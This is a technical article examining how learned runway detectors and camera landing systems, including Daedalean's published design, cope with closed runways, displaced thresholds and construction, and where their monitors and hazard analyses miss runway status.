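# Closed runways, construction and displaced thresholds: how learned runway detectors cope with temporary airport changes

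## How airports change temporarily, and how camera landing systems work

A runway detector is a neural network that finds runways in images from a camera on an aircraft and draws a box around each one. Aircraft makers and research institutes are building landing systems around these detectors, which they train mostly on images of airports in their normal condition.

Airports change temporarily when worn pavement is repaired, lighting cables are replaced or cranes go up near the approach path. During the work, the airport operator may close a runway, shorten it or move the point from which aircraft may land. Some of these changes last for months and others for a single night. Charts and databases still show the surveyed state, meaning the airport as it was before any temporary change.

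In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets the rules for marking such changes, mainly in *Operational Safety on Airports During Construction* (2017), an advisory circular still listed as active in 2026. Most other countries base their rules on Annex 14, the airport standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for civil aviation. The current wording on closed runways comes from ICAO's *Adoption of Amendment 18 to Annex 14, Volume I* (2025) and has applied since 27 November 2025. A country may depart from an ICAO standard if it reports the difference, so the same kind of closure can look different from one country to the next.

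### Four kinds of temporary change

The simplest case is a full closure: no aircraft may land on the runway or take off from it.

A shortened runway, which the FAA calls a partially closed runway, has one end closed to taxiing, landing and take-off in either direction while the rest stays open. The closed part generally ends at a taxiway. If it ends anywhere else, crews have to taxi along the open runway to reach its new starting point, which the FAA considers undesirable.

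A displaced threshold can look like a partial runway closure from the air, but it means something different. The threshold is the marked start of the part of a runway on which aircraft may land. An operator moves it down the runway when arriving aircraft would otherwise pass too close to an obstacle or have too little safe ground short of their landing point. Aircraft landing in that direction must then touch down beyond the new threshold, but the pavement before it normally stays available for take-off in the same direction and for both landing and take-off in the opposite direction. The FAA warns that an operator who confuses a displaced threshold with a partial closure may issue an inaccurate notice to pilots and create a hazard.

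Displacing a threshold and closing part of a runway have different effects on declared distances, the official lengths available for take-off and landing in each direction. If the operator of a 3,000-metre runway displaces one threshold by 400 metres, the landing distance from that end drops to 2,600 metres, but the take-off run from the same end can remain 3,000. If the operator instead closes those 400 metres, at most 2,600 metres are available for take-off or landing in either direction, and often less, because aircraft also need a clear margin between the end of the runway and the works.

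The fourth case is construction beside a runway that stays open. The runway itself stays the same, but its surroundings fill with vehicles, spoil heaps and floodlights. While the runway is in use, the FAA allows no construction inside its safety area, the prepared ground around it that limits damage when an aircraft lands short, overruns or veers off. Operators may not stockpile material there either, and should if possible keep it out of a wider object-free area too. They can temporarily shrink the safety area if they restrict the runway to aircraft that need a smaller one, which allows construction closer to the pavement.

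### Marking a closed runway

For a temporary closure, the FAA requires a yellow X at each end of the runway, on or as near as practicable to the runway's painted numbers. A US Navy training manual, *Closed Hazardous And Other Area Markings*, specifies a closed-runway cross measuring 60 feet (18 metres) from tip to tip, with arms 10 feet (3 metres) wide. A US military marking manual, *TM 5-823-4*, includes a normal pattern and an alternative that crews can see more easily on final approach, and airfields may use either. An operator that cannot paint the pavement may make the cross from fabric, coloured plastic or plywood sheets.

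When a runway closes permanently, the FAA requires the operator to remove the threshold markings, runway numbers and touchdown-zone markings, and to place a cross every 1,000 feet. It does not generally require this for a temporary closure, although the operator may have to cover some markings during long works. So a runway that closes for a week will often look the same as it did the week before, apart from a cross at each end.

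ICAO's crosses are white and go at each end of the closed runway, with more in between so that no gap exceeds 300 metres. For temporary closures, this is a recommendation, not a binding standard. British military airfields use the same layout, but under the UK Military Aviation Authority's *Permanent Fixed Wing Aerodrome*, an underlined cross can mark a closed runway that remains fit for an emergency landing. Software that reads these markings therefore has to handle two colours, several shapes, and one symbol for runways that are closed except in an emergency.

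The lighted X is an upright, illuminated cross. The FAA prefers it to paint for temporary closures and asks operators who have one to use it day and night, at each end of the runway and facing arriving aircraft. It is required when night work needs the runway lights on. A closed runway with its lights on is dangerous because it looks open. Where two runways lie close together, the lighted X may not fit beside the numbers without intruding on the neighbouring runway's safety area. The operator then moves it farther down the closed runway and lays a flat yellow X on the numbers.

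ICAO did not add a lighted cross to Annex 14 until Amendment 18. The cross is meant to reduce unintended landings at night or in poor visibility when electricians need the runway lights on. It flashes white, one second on and one second off, and each branch has at least five lights and is at least about 6 metres long. Its control system is separate from that of the runway lights. Airports should provide the cross "where operationally desirable", so many closures will not have one.

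### Marking a shortened runway or a displaced threshold

The FAA does not allow crosses on a runway that is partially closed or has a displaced threshold, because part of the runway is still open. A crew approaching a shortened American runway will therefore not see one. ICAO, by contrast, uses white crosses to mark a closed portion of a runway as well as a fully closed one.

The FAA scheme uses a new set of ordinary markings. At the temporary start of the runway, the operator paints a threshold bar, a white line across the runway's full width, and repeats the runway numbers. On a shortened runway, yellow chevrons show that the closed pavement is unfit for take-off or landing. Before a displaced threshold, white arrows and arrowheads lead up to the bar. In both cases the operator removes or covers the old markings short of the new threshold, along with the aiming-point marking, the pair of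 broad stripes at which pilots aim their descent. Touchdown-zone markings farther along and the old centre-line pattern may stay, although they are then at the wrong distance from the new threshold.

When a marking is scrubbed off, the cleaned patch of pavement keeps its outline and can look like the marking itself from the air, which matters for cameras. The FAA therefore tells operators to treat the gaps between the stripes and numbers too. Operators who cannot paint on the pavement at all may place white threshold bars and yellow arrowheads on the ground on both sides of the runway, which leaves no new threshold line on the pavement between them.

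Lighting changes as well. On a shortened runway, the operator disconnects or covers the edge and threshold lights of the closed part. Ahead of a displaced threshold, the edge lights stay on but shine red towards arriving aircraft. In both cases, the approach lights at the affected end go out of service, and temporary threshold lights mark the new start if aircraft will land at night or in instrument conditions. The lights beside the runway that show pilots whether they are too high or too low still point to the old touchdown area, so an operator may move them or switch them off. The FAA acknowledges that moving them can be very expensive. ICAO's *Annex 14* (2022) recommends providing such lights at a temporarily displaced threshold where, for example, jets use the runway.

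The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB, 2025) found that ICAO's Annex 14 had offered no standard sign or other visual aid to alert crews to a temporary change in the length available for take-off. The recent Amendment 18 requires orange signs with black lettering wherever there is an operational need to indicate changed declared distances. These signs stand beside taxiways, where departing crews can read them, so they are of little use to an aircraft on approach.

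Barricades also serve traffic on the ground. Operators place them across every taxiway that leads onto a closed runway to stop taxiing aircraft. Next to open runways and taxiways, the FAA limits them to 18 inches (46 centimetres) in height, so that an aircraft can strike one without much damage, and wants them in orange and white with red lights. An arriving crew might see a line of small objects near the runway edge, if anything.

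### Closures with little or no marking

The FAA (2023) warns in its manual for pilots that a closed runway may have no visual indication, depending on the reason for the closure, its length, the layout of the airfield, and whether the airport has a control tower and when the tower is open. It tells pilots to check the notices and the airport's recorded broadcast. ICAO lets airports omit the cross when a closure is short and air traffic controllers give adequate warning.

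The FAA may also waive some of its marking requirements for shortened runways and displaced thresholds at quiet airports, or where the change lasts days rather than weeks. It is stricter about taxiway entrances, and wants every one blocked, with traffic cones if necessary, even when a runway closes for only 10 or 15 minutes.

These exemptions are sensible enough for a human crew. Painting and removing an 18-metre cross would take longer than a two-hour inspection, and a controller can refuse landing clearance. But the exemptions depend on somebody on board hearing the controller or having read the notice, and software that has only a camera can do neither.

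### How airports announce a change, and why databases miss it

Pilots are officially told of temporary or recent changes through notices called NOTAMs. In the United States, only the airport operator can close or open a runway, and only the operator may issue or cancel a NOTAM about conditions on the airport. The operator either enters the notice in an FAA system or passes the information to an FAA flight service station, which publishes it. The text is terse. In a controller's account, AVweb's *Closure Conundrums*, the notice for a closed runway would read "RWY 9/27 CLSD", where 9 and 27 are the numbers at the runway's two ends. Crews read the relevant NOTAMs before departure. NOTAMs can contain mistakes, and the FAA asks anyone who believes one is missing or wrong to tell the airport operator.

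The second channel is the ATIS, a recorded radio broadcast of current airport information that crews listen to before departure or arrival. American controllers include construction closures and shortened runways in it. Arriving crews hear it much later than their pre-departure briefing, so it can include changes made while the aircraft was in the air. Small airports without a control tower usually have no ATIS.

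Onboard navigation databases follow a 28-day cycle. National authorities publish changes to runways, procedures and radio aids on common dates, and suppliers package the data so that airlines can load a new edition on each date. This suits permanent changes, which authorities plan long in advance. But a runway that closes on a Friday night and reopens on Monday falls entirely between two editions, and longer works often start, stop or change phase mid-cycle. Authorities also tend to announce temporary changes by notice and leave the permanent record alone, so that nobody has to change it back afterwards. An aircraft with an up-to-date database may therefore still hold the old surveyed position of a threshold that the operator moved last week.

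### How a camera landing system works

Airliners that land automatically today mostly follow radio beams from an instrument landing system on the ground, which many runways lack. According to Airbus' *How Wayfinder is Using Neural Networks for Vision-Based Autonomous Landing*, aircraft that can land themselves almost anywhere cannot rely on every airport having navigation equipment. A camera-based system can work without this equipment if the runway is visible.

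Camera landing systems usually work in three steps. *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026), a dataset and benchmark for runway detectors, describes a version taken from the Swiss company Daedalean. Daedalean's engineers had earlier reported to the FAA on landing guidance for small aircraft in *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021).

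First, the runway detector takes the whole image and puts a box around the runway, and the software crops the image to that box. A second network then locates features in the crop, typically the four corners of the runway and the lines along its edges. Two of those corners lie on the threshold. Finally, geometric software, usually with no learned components, uses the corners and lines to calculate the pose estimate, which is the aircraft's position and orientation relative to the runway.

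The third step needs at least one fact that the image cannot supply. A narrow runway close by and a wide runway far away can produce the same picture, so the software has to know the runway's real size, and in practice it uses the width. For a camera pointing roughly along the runway the relation is

w ≈ f × W / d

where W is the true width, d the distance to the point measured, w the width in the image in pixels, and f the focal length in pixels. The images that Bougacha and colleagues use are 1,024 pixels across and cover 60 degrees, which gives an f of about 887. A runway 45 metres wide then spans about 7 pixels at 6,000 metres and about 142 pixels at 280 metres. Turned round, the formula gives the distance, d ≈ f × W / w. At the far end of that range a one-pixel error in w shifts the distance by roughly 800 metres or more, so the software does better to fit all the corners and edges together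 than to trust one measurement.

The calculation depends on the runway as it was surveyed, because it takes the width from a stored record. Such records can be wrong even at an airport with no construction under way. Bougacha and colleagues started from an open database of runway corners and found that it was typically off by a few metres, and that the error could be larger where maintenance crews had repainted the markings or the satellite imagery was misaligned. They had to recompute the corners for each of their image sources before they could label the images.

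Cameras may also guide the aircraft after it touches down. In *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) worked through the safety case for a hypothetical system in which a neural network estimates the aircraft's sideways offset and heading relative to the centre line, and the autopilot uses those estimates to steer. They assumed the strictest level of design assurance, which applies to functions whose failure could be catastrophic.

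Engineers define an operational design domain (ODD) for such a system, which is the set of conditions under which it is designed to work. The ODD in *LARD 2.0* covers the approach from 6,000 to 280 metres before the threshold, within 3 degrees either side of the centre line and on a descent path between 1.8 and 5.2 degrees. It also requires good weather and a runway with a "piano", the row of parallel stripes that marks a normal threshold.

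That last condition may exclude a legitimate place to land from the domain, because a displaced threshold that follows the FAA circular needs only a bar, numbers and arrows. A runway under temporary closure usually keeps its piano, so it can meet every condition on the list, none of which concerns whether the runway is open.

Some designs add an out-of-distribution detector, which flags inputs unlike those engineers developed the network for. A common method represents each image as a list of numbers taken from inside the network, measures how far that list is from those of the training images, and flags the image if the distance exceeds a set limit. Heavy snow or a large yellow cross close to the camera might trigger the detector. It cannot detect a closure that the operator has not marked, because the runway looks the same as when it was open.

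Anyone who designs, certifies or flies with such a system needs to know how it behaves when the airport has changed since engineers collected its training images and loaded its database. They also need to know whether it must check its output against current notices before a crew or autopilot relies on it.

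## What the geometry predicts when a threshold moves or a runway closes

The mathematics of the pose estimate settles part of the question before anyone flies a camera towards a closed runway. In a design that uses the four corners, the software looks for the pose from which the stored runway would look most like the one in the image. It does so by minimising

Σ ‖ yₖ − project(ξₖ, pose) ‖²

where yₖ is the pixel position of corner k, ξₖ is its stored position on the ground, and "project" is the camera formula that turns a ground position into a pixel for a given pose.

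Closing a runway changes none of these quantities. The corners stay where they were and the stored record still describes them correctly, so the pose estimate is as accurate as before. A cross laid over the runway numbers lies inside the rectangle and might interfere with detection, but if the network still finds the corners, the calculation runs as normal.

### Why a closed runway passes a consistency check

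Some designs check the reported corners against the runway's known shape. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, adapted a method from satellite navigation, where receivers use spare signals to detect a faulty satellite. Four corners give eight measurements, a horizontal and a vertical one for each, and a pose has six unknowns, leaving two spare measurements. The software calculates the pose that best fits the reported corners, uses it to project the stored corners back into the image, and measures the gaps, called residuals, between the projected and reported corners. It weighs the residuals against the network's uncertainty for each corner and rejects the image if the total is larger than chance would explain.

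For a rectangle on the ground, the two spare measurements test whether the corners are square and whether the ratio of length to width matches the record. A closed runway meets both conditions.

The check does catch errors that distort the shape. In one failure that Valentin and colleagues illustrate, the network placed the far end of a runway 184 metres nearer than it was, and no possible pose fitted all four corners. When they imposed the same error on the predictions for their validation images, the residuals were clearly different from normal ones. They also note that if the errors in all the corners are perfectly correlated, the corners can fit some other pose exactly, leaving no residual. This could happen with two parallel runways of equal size if the network detected the closed one.

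### A threshold moved by 600 metres

A displaced threshold does change the target. Take a system that flies a 3-degree path aimed 305 metres beyond the threshold, which is the reference point in *LARD 2.0*. The operator moves the threshold 600 metres down the runway, and the system still aims at the old point. At a distance x before the old threshold, its height is

h = (x + 305) × tan 3°

and the height it should have is (x + 905) × tan 3°. The difference is 600 × tan 3°, or about 31 metres, at every point on the approach. The aircraft crosses the old threshold at 16 metres when it should be at 47. It meets the pavement 295 metres short of the new threshold, although a flare, in which the aircraft raises its nose just before touchdown to slow the descent, would carry it somewhat farther.

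If the operator displaced the threshold because of a crane under the approach, the aircraft loses the extra clearance the change was supposed to provide. It may also land on pavement where another aircraft is lining up for take-off. If the operator has shortened the runway, there could be a trench or machinery on that pavement.

Limits on the approach angle give little warning. The Daedalean system that Balduzzi and colleagues described works between 2 and 0.3 nautical miles from the threshold, at angles of 2.5 to 8 degrees above a point 150 feet (46 metres) past it. Here is the same low approach, with the angle measured from the new threshold:

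| Distance before old threshold | Distance before new threshold | Height | Angle above the point 46 m past the new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,704 m (2 nautical miles) | 4,304 m | 210 m | 2.8° |
| 2,000 m | 2,600 m | 121 m | 2.6° |
| 1,000 m | 1,600 m | 68 m | 2.4° |
| 280 m | 880 m | 31 m | 1.9° |

Measured from the new threshold, the aircraft stays inside the window until it is about 1,400 metres from the old threshold and 89 metres above the ground. Only a system that measures from the new threshold could give even this late warning, and such a system would not be flying the low path in the first place. Measured from the old threshold, the angle rises from 3.2 to 4.3 degrees over the operating range and never comes near a limit.

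### Whether the network marks the old threshold or the new one

If the network marks the old threshold, the image agrees with the stored record and the residuals stay small. Comparing the camera's estimate with a satellite position does not reveal the error either, because the comparison relies on stored runway coordinates, which also describe the old threshold. Every check passes, so the aircraft flies the low path.

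If the network marks the new threshold, the outcome depends on the design. Daedalean's calculation takes only the runway's width and slope from the database. The network reports six numbers: two coordinates for the point where the runway's sides would meet on the horizon, three angles, and the distance in pixels from that point to the threshold. Balduzzi and colleagues found that the calculated height does not depend on the pixel distance. Moving the threshold therefore adds 600 metres to the calculated distance without changing the height, and the guidance correctly leads to the new threshold. But the calculation needs all six measurements to solve for six unknowns, so none are left to check the runway's shape. The same design would guide an aircraft just as smoothly to a threshold that the network had put in the wrong place.

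A design that stores all four corners would detect a mismatch. If the stored runway is 3,000 metres long and the one in the image is 2,400, the residuals grow. But the monitor can't identify the cause from the residuals, because they are the same whether the network reads a changed runway correctly or misplaces the threshold by 600 metres on an unchanged one. In the 184-metre failure, if construction had closed the last 184 metres of the runway, the network's answer would have been right, and the monitor would still have rejected it.

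Rejecting the measurement is fairly safe, since the crew lose the camera guidance and turn to other instruments. Software that tries to repair the measurement is more worrying. Satellite navigation systems can exclude a signal that looks faulty and continue with the rest, and the Stanford University group behind the runway monitor has named a similar step as future work. In a system that tracks many points along the runway edges, those points could all still match the record while the two corners at the new threshold did not. The software would then discard the corners and return to the old threshold.

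### A narrower runway

A wrong stored width instead changes the scale of the whole estimate. Suppose construction closes a 15-metre strip along one side of a 45-metre runway, and the network marks the 30 metres that remain open. In the formula d ≈ f × W / w, the software still uses 45 metres for W, but the pixel width w now corresponds to 30 metres, so it overstates the distance by half. An aircraft 2,000 metres from the threshold at a height of 121 metres appears to be 3,000 metres away at 181 metres.

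The calculated distance and height grow in the same proportion, so the angle above the threshold is still right and a glide-path display looks almost normal. A small error remains because the aiming distance of 305 metres does not scale with them. An autopilot holding what it calculates as a 3-degree path would aim 203 metres past the threshold instead of 305, and would fly about 5 metres low. The height error matters more near the ground. If the autopilot starts its flare at a calculated height of 15 metres, and no other sensor supplies the height, its true height is 10 metres.

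If the network marks the old edges instead, the distance is correct, but the aircraft lines up 7.5 metres from the middle of the open strip, on the side nearer the works.

A small version of the scale error has occurred in flight. On 31 March 2021, with FAA staff observing, Daedalean flew its prototype to runway 12R at Vero Beach in Florida, which the networks had not seen in training. On the first approach, the system slightly underestimated both distance and height compared with GPS, while the glide angle stayed within 0.3 degrees of the GPS track. Balduzzi and colleagues traced the offset to a slightly wrong runway width in the database. The formula implies that the stored width was too small. The runway is 32 metres wide, so a record 1.6 metres too narrow, for example, would shorten the calculated distance by 5 per cent, or 185 metres at 2 nautical miles. Without the GPS recording, the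 glide angle would have given the engineers little sign of the error.

### What integrity monitors guarantee

A residual check can miss a fault, so aviation authorities also require a bound on the error of any estimate that passes. This bound, called the protection level, holds with a stated probability even if a fault has gone undetected. If it exceeds the largest error that is safe for the operation, the system declares itself unavailable. *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues, 2026) derives protection levels for runway cameras.

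One simulation used a runway 50 metres wide and 3 kilometres long, seen by a 12-megapixel camera with errors of about one pixel in each corner coordinate. With only the four corners, the protection level at a distance of 2 kilometres exceeded 700 metres along the runway and was between 24 and 52 metres sideways and vertically. When another sensor supplied the aircraft's orientation, the levels fell to less than 140 metres along the runway, about 2.5 metres sideways and about 6 metres vertically.

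The displaced threshold in the worked example shifts the target by 600 metres along the runway and 31 metres in height. Errors of that size are within or close to what the camera-only system has to tolerate, but far outside the limits of a system with known orientation. An inertial sensor could therefore make a mismatch with the record much easier to detect, if the network marks the new threshold. The comparison is rough because the protection levels allow for only one bad corner, while moving a threshold shifts two.

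Four corners are too few to monitor for two faults at once. Bruvik and colleagues assume that each corner fails independently with a probability of 1 in 10,000, so the chance of exactly two bad corners is about 6 in 100 million, which is negligible against their total risk budget of 1 in 100,000. Independence is a reasonable assumption for a network's random errors, but not for construction work, which moves both threshold corners together on every approach until the work ends. Extra points along the runway help with the general problem. In the simulation, going from 4 points to 30 cut the protection level along the runway from over 400 metres to below 26 metres at a distance of 1 kilometre. But those points also come from the stored record, so the tighter bound doesn't protect against a record that is out of date.

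A design from the French company Safran and the aviation university ENAC has the same limit. It takes the positions of runway landmarks from the Aeronautical Information Publication, a state's official published record of its airports and procedures. In *Vision-Integrated Systems for Safety-Critical Aviation Applications*, Thys, Macabiau and colleagues define an integrity failure as a navigation error that exceeds the alert limit without a timely warning. They model two kinds of abnormal error from the camera's surroundings. In the first, the detected feature does not belong to the intended runway. In the second, the software pairs the feature with the wrong stored coordinates. If a network marked a new threshold and the software paired it with the old coordinates, that would be an error of the second kind. They set the rate of such failures at 1.6 in 10,000 approaches, slightly above a figure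 suggested in earlier research, and acknowledge that cameras lack the decades of operating experience behind satellite navigation.

A network that marks the old threshold makes neither error. The aircraft's calculated position is correct to within a few metres, but the aircraft is heading for the wrong place. By Thys and colleagues' definition, the navigation can be faultless even if the aircraft touches down 295 metres short of the new threshold or on a closed runway.

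Better monitoring of the same kind will not fix this, because a monitor only bounds the distance between the estimated position and the true one. The airport operator decides whether the runway is open, and no term in the equations represents that decision. Software can get the runway's status from markings in the image, if its designers have trained a network to read them, or from a source other than the camera.

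### Which threshold a real network would mark

Geometry predicts the consequences of marking either the old threshold or the new one, but only tests on images of altered runways can show which one a given network marks. The cue in the image is small. From 2 nautical miles, the 600 metres between them span about 7 pixels of image height in the pictures that Bougacha and colleagues use, and about 58 in the camera that Bruvik and colleagues simulated.

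Where a detector places the runway corners also depends on its training labels. Bougacha and colleagues calibrated their runway corners from the base of the "piano key" threshold markings. A displaced threshold may not have these markings, while their outline can remain at the old threshold after they are scrubbed off, and the pavement edges still run to the old end. A network trained on such labels could plausibly place the corners at either threshold.

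It could also mark a point in between. Valentin and colleagues' network produces a map of likely positions for each corner and takes their weighted average to get one position. If the map has one peak at the old threshold and another at the new one, the average falls on pavement with no threshold marking. Ideally the network would report a large uncertainty for that corner, but Valentin and colleagues warn that its uncertainty figures are reliable only on the kind of data it handles well. On unfamiliar images, it may report low uncertainty for a badly wrong position. A network might also mark the old threshold from far away and the new one once the bar and arrows become clear, and the calculated aiming point would then jump 600 metres partway through the descent.

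## What published designs and safety analyses say about closed runways

Design documents record whether the engineers considered runway closures and which part of the system they expected to deal with them. They cannot establish which threshold a network marks, or whether it treats a runway with a cross on it as a place to land. The most detailed public example is the 2021 report by Balduzzi and colleagues on Daedalean's landing system, which follows one design from its operating limits through to a hazard analysis.

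In one published design, the system "must not mistake a taxiway, an access road ...". Its operating limits also restrict it to runways that are "active, marked, hard surface, present in onboard database".

The list of terms does not define "active". Pilots and controllers usually mean the runway in use at that moment, but a designer might mean any runway the airport has not abandoned, which is all the onboard database can confirm.

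The same list defines the threshold as the end of the runway closest to the aircraft, which is correct for most runways but not for those with a displaced threshold. The operating limits do not mention displaced thresholds, temporary or permanent.

### The system behind the document

Daedalean and the FAA did the work between September 2020 and September 2021, and the FAA released the report on 23 May 2022, according to AVweb (2022). The report describes a prototype. Balduzzi and colleagues say the design was still in development and that project scope and confidentiality prevented a full certification exercise.

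Destinus (2026), an aerospace and defence group, bought Daedalean in January 2026 for 180 million Swiss francs, about 225 million US dollars. It said that Daedalean's team would keep working on civil aviation, including pilot assistance and navigation. The 2021 design still matters because other researchers have built on it, including Bougacha and colleagues, who adopted its three-step structure.

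Balduzzi and colleagues consider two uses. In the first, a pilot flies the aircraft, and a cockpit screen highlights every runway in view that is suitable for landing. The pilot picks one, the software matches it to the database, and guidance begins. In the second, the aircraft has no pilot, the flight plan specifies the runway, and the camera system feeds an autopilot.

The final choice of runway comes from outside the camera system. A crew that has read the notices will not pick a closed runway, but a flight plan filed before the closure may still include it. A system that highlights only suitable runways has already ruled some out, so its designers need to say how it recognises an unsuitable one.

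### Where the rule drops out

Daedalean and European regulators developed the W-shaped process for machine learning. In it, engineers turn operating limits into parameters, use the parameters to choose training and test images, and then check the results against the requirements. The table shows what happens to the closed-runway rule at each step.

| Part of the analysis | What it covers | Runway status included? |
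|---|---|---|
| Operating limits | Distance, angles, daylight, visibility, kind of runway | Yes |
| Onboard database | Name, coordinates of both ends, width, slope | No |
| Operating parameters | Aircraft position and attitude, sun, season, weather, runway lights, terrain, runway size and type, parallel runways | No |
| Sample requirements | Computing speed, outputs, image quality, distance, height, angle | No |
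| Data coverage | Aircraft position and attitude, sun, season, weather, runway size, terrain | No |
| Failure conditions | Lost or false detection, lost or wrong guidance, faulty monitoring | No |

The operating parameter closest to runway status is whether the runway lights are on, but this is a poor substitute because the lights may be on at a closed runway or off at an open one in daylight.

The sample requirements apply to the second network, which measures the runway's shape. One requires the network to output "runway geometry corresponding to a runway within the image". A network that accurately outlines a closed runway meets this requirement.

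Some of the gaps may have innocent explanations. The published requirements are only a sample, and Daedalean may have had a fuller set. Rejecting closed runways would also more naturally fall to the first network, the runway detector. Balduzzi and colleagues say little about it because Daedalean had already analysed similar networks in two reports with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA).

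It is harder to explain why runway status is missing from the data coverage analysis, whose purpose is to find gaps in the images. Balduzzi and colleagues divide each continuous parameter, such as distance, into n equal intervals. With m such parameters, and others that take a fixed set of values, the number of cells is

n^m × |D₁| × |D₂| × … × |Dₚ|

where |D₁| is the number of values the first fixed parameter can take, and so on. The coverage ratio is the share of cells that contain at least one image. For aircraft position, with 10 intervals per parameter, there were 1,000 cells, and Daedalean had images in about 700 of them.

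This ratio accounts only for the parameters that are listed. Adding runway status (open or closed) would double the grid to 2,000 cells. If no image showed a closed runway, the ratio would fall from 70 to 35 per cent, and more flights to open runways could never raise it above 50 per cent.

Balduzzi and colleagues name poor weather, runways wider than 50 metres and desert surroundings as gaps they wanted to fill, but they do not mention closed runways. Yet they warn that failing to identify the operating space correctly is a major cause of machine-learning failures in the real world.

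The published analysis offers a way to repair this. It proposes that engineers assign each system requirement to hardware, software or data. If they assigned a closed-runway rule to data, they would collect images of crosses and train the detector to reject runways that carry them. If they assigned it to software, the system would compare the chosen runway with a record of closures. Training on crosses cannot work for a closure without markings, so a complete design needs the software check, whether or not it also uses the training. The analysis does not assign the rule to either data or software.

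### How the filters treat a closed runway

One of the design's several ways to discard false detections is a tracker, which follows each detection from frame to frame and offers a runway for selection only after a minimum number of detections. This removes random errors. If a false detection has probability p in each frame, and each must fall inside a small fraction A of the image to line up with the last, the chance of n in a row is at most (A × p)ⁿ, which is one in a thousand trillion when A is 1 per cent, p is 10 per cent and n is 5.

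A closed runway stays in the same place and looks like a runway in every frame, so detecting it is not a random error. In one of Balduzzi and colleagues' examples, the network misses a real runway in 5 per cent of frames and the tracker needs five consecutive detections to lock on. The average delay is 5.84 frames, just under a second. The tracker would lock on to a closed runway just as quickly if the network detected it as reliably as an open one.

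The software next uses the aircraft's rough position to compare what the camera detects with nearby runways in the database. A straight road 10 kilometres from the nearest airport matches no entry, so the software can discard it. Balduzzi and colleagues conclude that false detections can remain only close to an actual runway. A taxiway beside the runway might therefore still be mistaken for it, although its coordinates and width should usually distinguish the two.

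A temporarily closed runway is still in the database with the correct coordinates, width and slope, so it matches as well as it did before the closure. A more accurate database improves the match. The software can't detect the closure because none of the four fields it compares records the runway's status. The filter does work for permanent closures, once the authorities have withdrawn the runway and the airline has loaded the new edition of the database.

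Balduzzi and colleagues suggest that later versions might not need the database if they estimate the runway's width and slope from onboard sensors. This would fix the stored-width error described earlier, but it would also remove the only component that could reject a permanently closed runway, which is also the most obvious place to store a temporary closure.

On two approaches to one of the parallel runways at Vero Beach, the other runway came into the camera's view first. Daedalean's software detected both, failed to identify which was the target and gave no guidance. For a production version, Daedalean planned to show the pilot every detection and ask for confirmation. If one of the runways is closed, this safeguard works only when the pilot knows which one.

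### The hazard tables

The hazard analysis sorts failures into five categories: tracking something that is not a runway, missing a runway, losing one temporarily, finding one too late, and giving incorrect guidance. Balduzzi and colleagues define incorrect guidance as a reported position that is too far from the true one, or farther from it than the reported uncertainty justifies.

If the system guides an aircraft accurately to a closed runway, it has tracked a real runway and reported the position correctly, so the outcome fits none of the five categories.

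The tables that follow list ten failure conditions for pilot assistance and eight for full autonomy, none involving a closure. The closest entry in the pilot-assistance table is a false detection, which Balduzzi and colleagues rate as minor because the system shows the crew a thumbnail of what it has found, and the crew can see that it does not match the runway. This works well for a road or a river, but a thumbnail of a closed runway does match. The crew would have to notice a cross in the small picture or out of the window, and some closures have no cross.

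The safety analyses rate unnoticed wrong guidance as major when a pilot is on board, because the crew should spot the error visually and correct the approach. All these ratings assume daylight and good visibility, which help a crew see that the aircraft is off course but not that a runway is closed if the closure is unmarked.

For the autonomous aircraft, they rate the same failure as catastrophic because it could end with the aircraft flying into the ground. They add that such a system needs an independent function to monitor or cross-check the guidance using data from other sensors. Satellite and inertial sensors can catch a wrong position, but on an accurate approach to a closed runway their readings would match the camera's, so the cross-check would have to include information about the runway itself.

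The table for the autonomous case has no entry for a false detection. Partly for that reason, the detection function gets design assurance level D, for failures with minor effects, while guidance and monitoring get level A, the strictest. Level D would be too low if the detector had to reject closed runways for an aircraft without a pilot, since the aircraft could miss the cross and land among construction vehicles. Balduzzi and colleagues include the autonomous case only as an example outside their project's scope, so its ratings are provisional.

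They also drew a tree of possible causes for unnoticed wrong guidance, including wrong runway dimensions in the database, a lock on an object that is not a runway, and a crew that selects the wrong runway. A closure would fit most easily under the last of these, as a crew error. That may be a reasonable division of labour with a pilot on board, but it means that no function in the system carries out the rule about closed runways.

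### What the out-of-distribution monitors measure

Balduzzi and colleagues describe two kinds of monitor for unfamiliar inputs. The first uses ordinary software to check the aircraft's rough position against the permitted approach volume and to measure image properties such as brightness, contrast and sharpness. A closed runway on a clear day is as bright and sharp as an open one, so these image measurements are unlikely to reveal the closure.

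The second kind relies on the networks' own uncertainty. Daedalean trained four copies of the runway-measuring network from different random starting points. Each copy estimates the six numbers that describe the runway in the image, along with the likely error in each. The software combines the estimates into one table of variances and covariances, V, which grows when the copies report large errors or disagree with one another. The out-of-distribution score is the size of that table after scaling:

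score = ‖ Vᵢⱼ / (sᵢ × sⱼ) ‖

where sᵢ is the average spread of measurement i on the training images. If the score exceeds a set limit, the monitor flags the image.

The score therefore depends on how well the networks can measure the runway, and a closed runway with crisp edges is easy to measure. A cross would raise the score only if it interfered with the measurement, for example by making the threshold harder for the networks to locate.

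Another of their tests suggests that a cross might have little effect. They blurred 8-by-8-pixel squares of a 128-by-128 crop one at a time and recorded how far the calculated position moved. The networks were most sensitive to the runway's corners and lines and to the horizon, and changes elsewhere mattered little, as the designers wanted. But at Buochs, a Swiss airfield, the networks relied less on the corners and more on the surroundings as the aircraft came closer. Construction beside a runway changes those surroundings, so it might disturb the measurement more than a cross would, though nobody tested either case.

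Balduzzi and colleagues list three kinds of images for evaluating a monitor: approaches outside the operating limits, images with visual faults, and crops that contain no runway. Closed runways belong in the first group because the limits allow only active runways. Daedalean's published evaluation used only the third group, consisting of false detections that the runway detector had produced in flight.

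The monitor separated these well from ordinary runway images. At the chosen limit, the reported recall is 96.4 per cent and the reported precision is 98.6 per cent. Recall rises as the limit is loosened, so the figures most likely mean that the monitor accepted 96.4 per cent of the valid images and that 98.6 per cent of the images it accepted were valid. The valid images it rejected showed runways that were very far away, very close or hard to see. These results are good evidence that the monitor can tell a runway from a field, but they do not carry over to closed runways, which are still runways.

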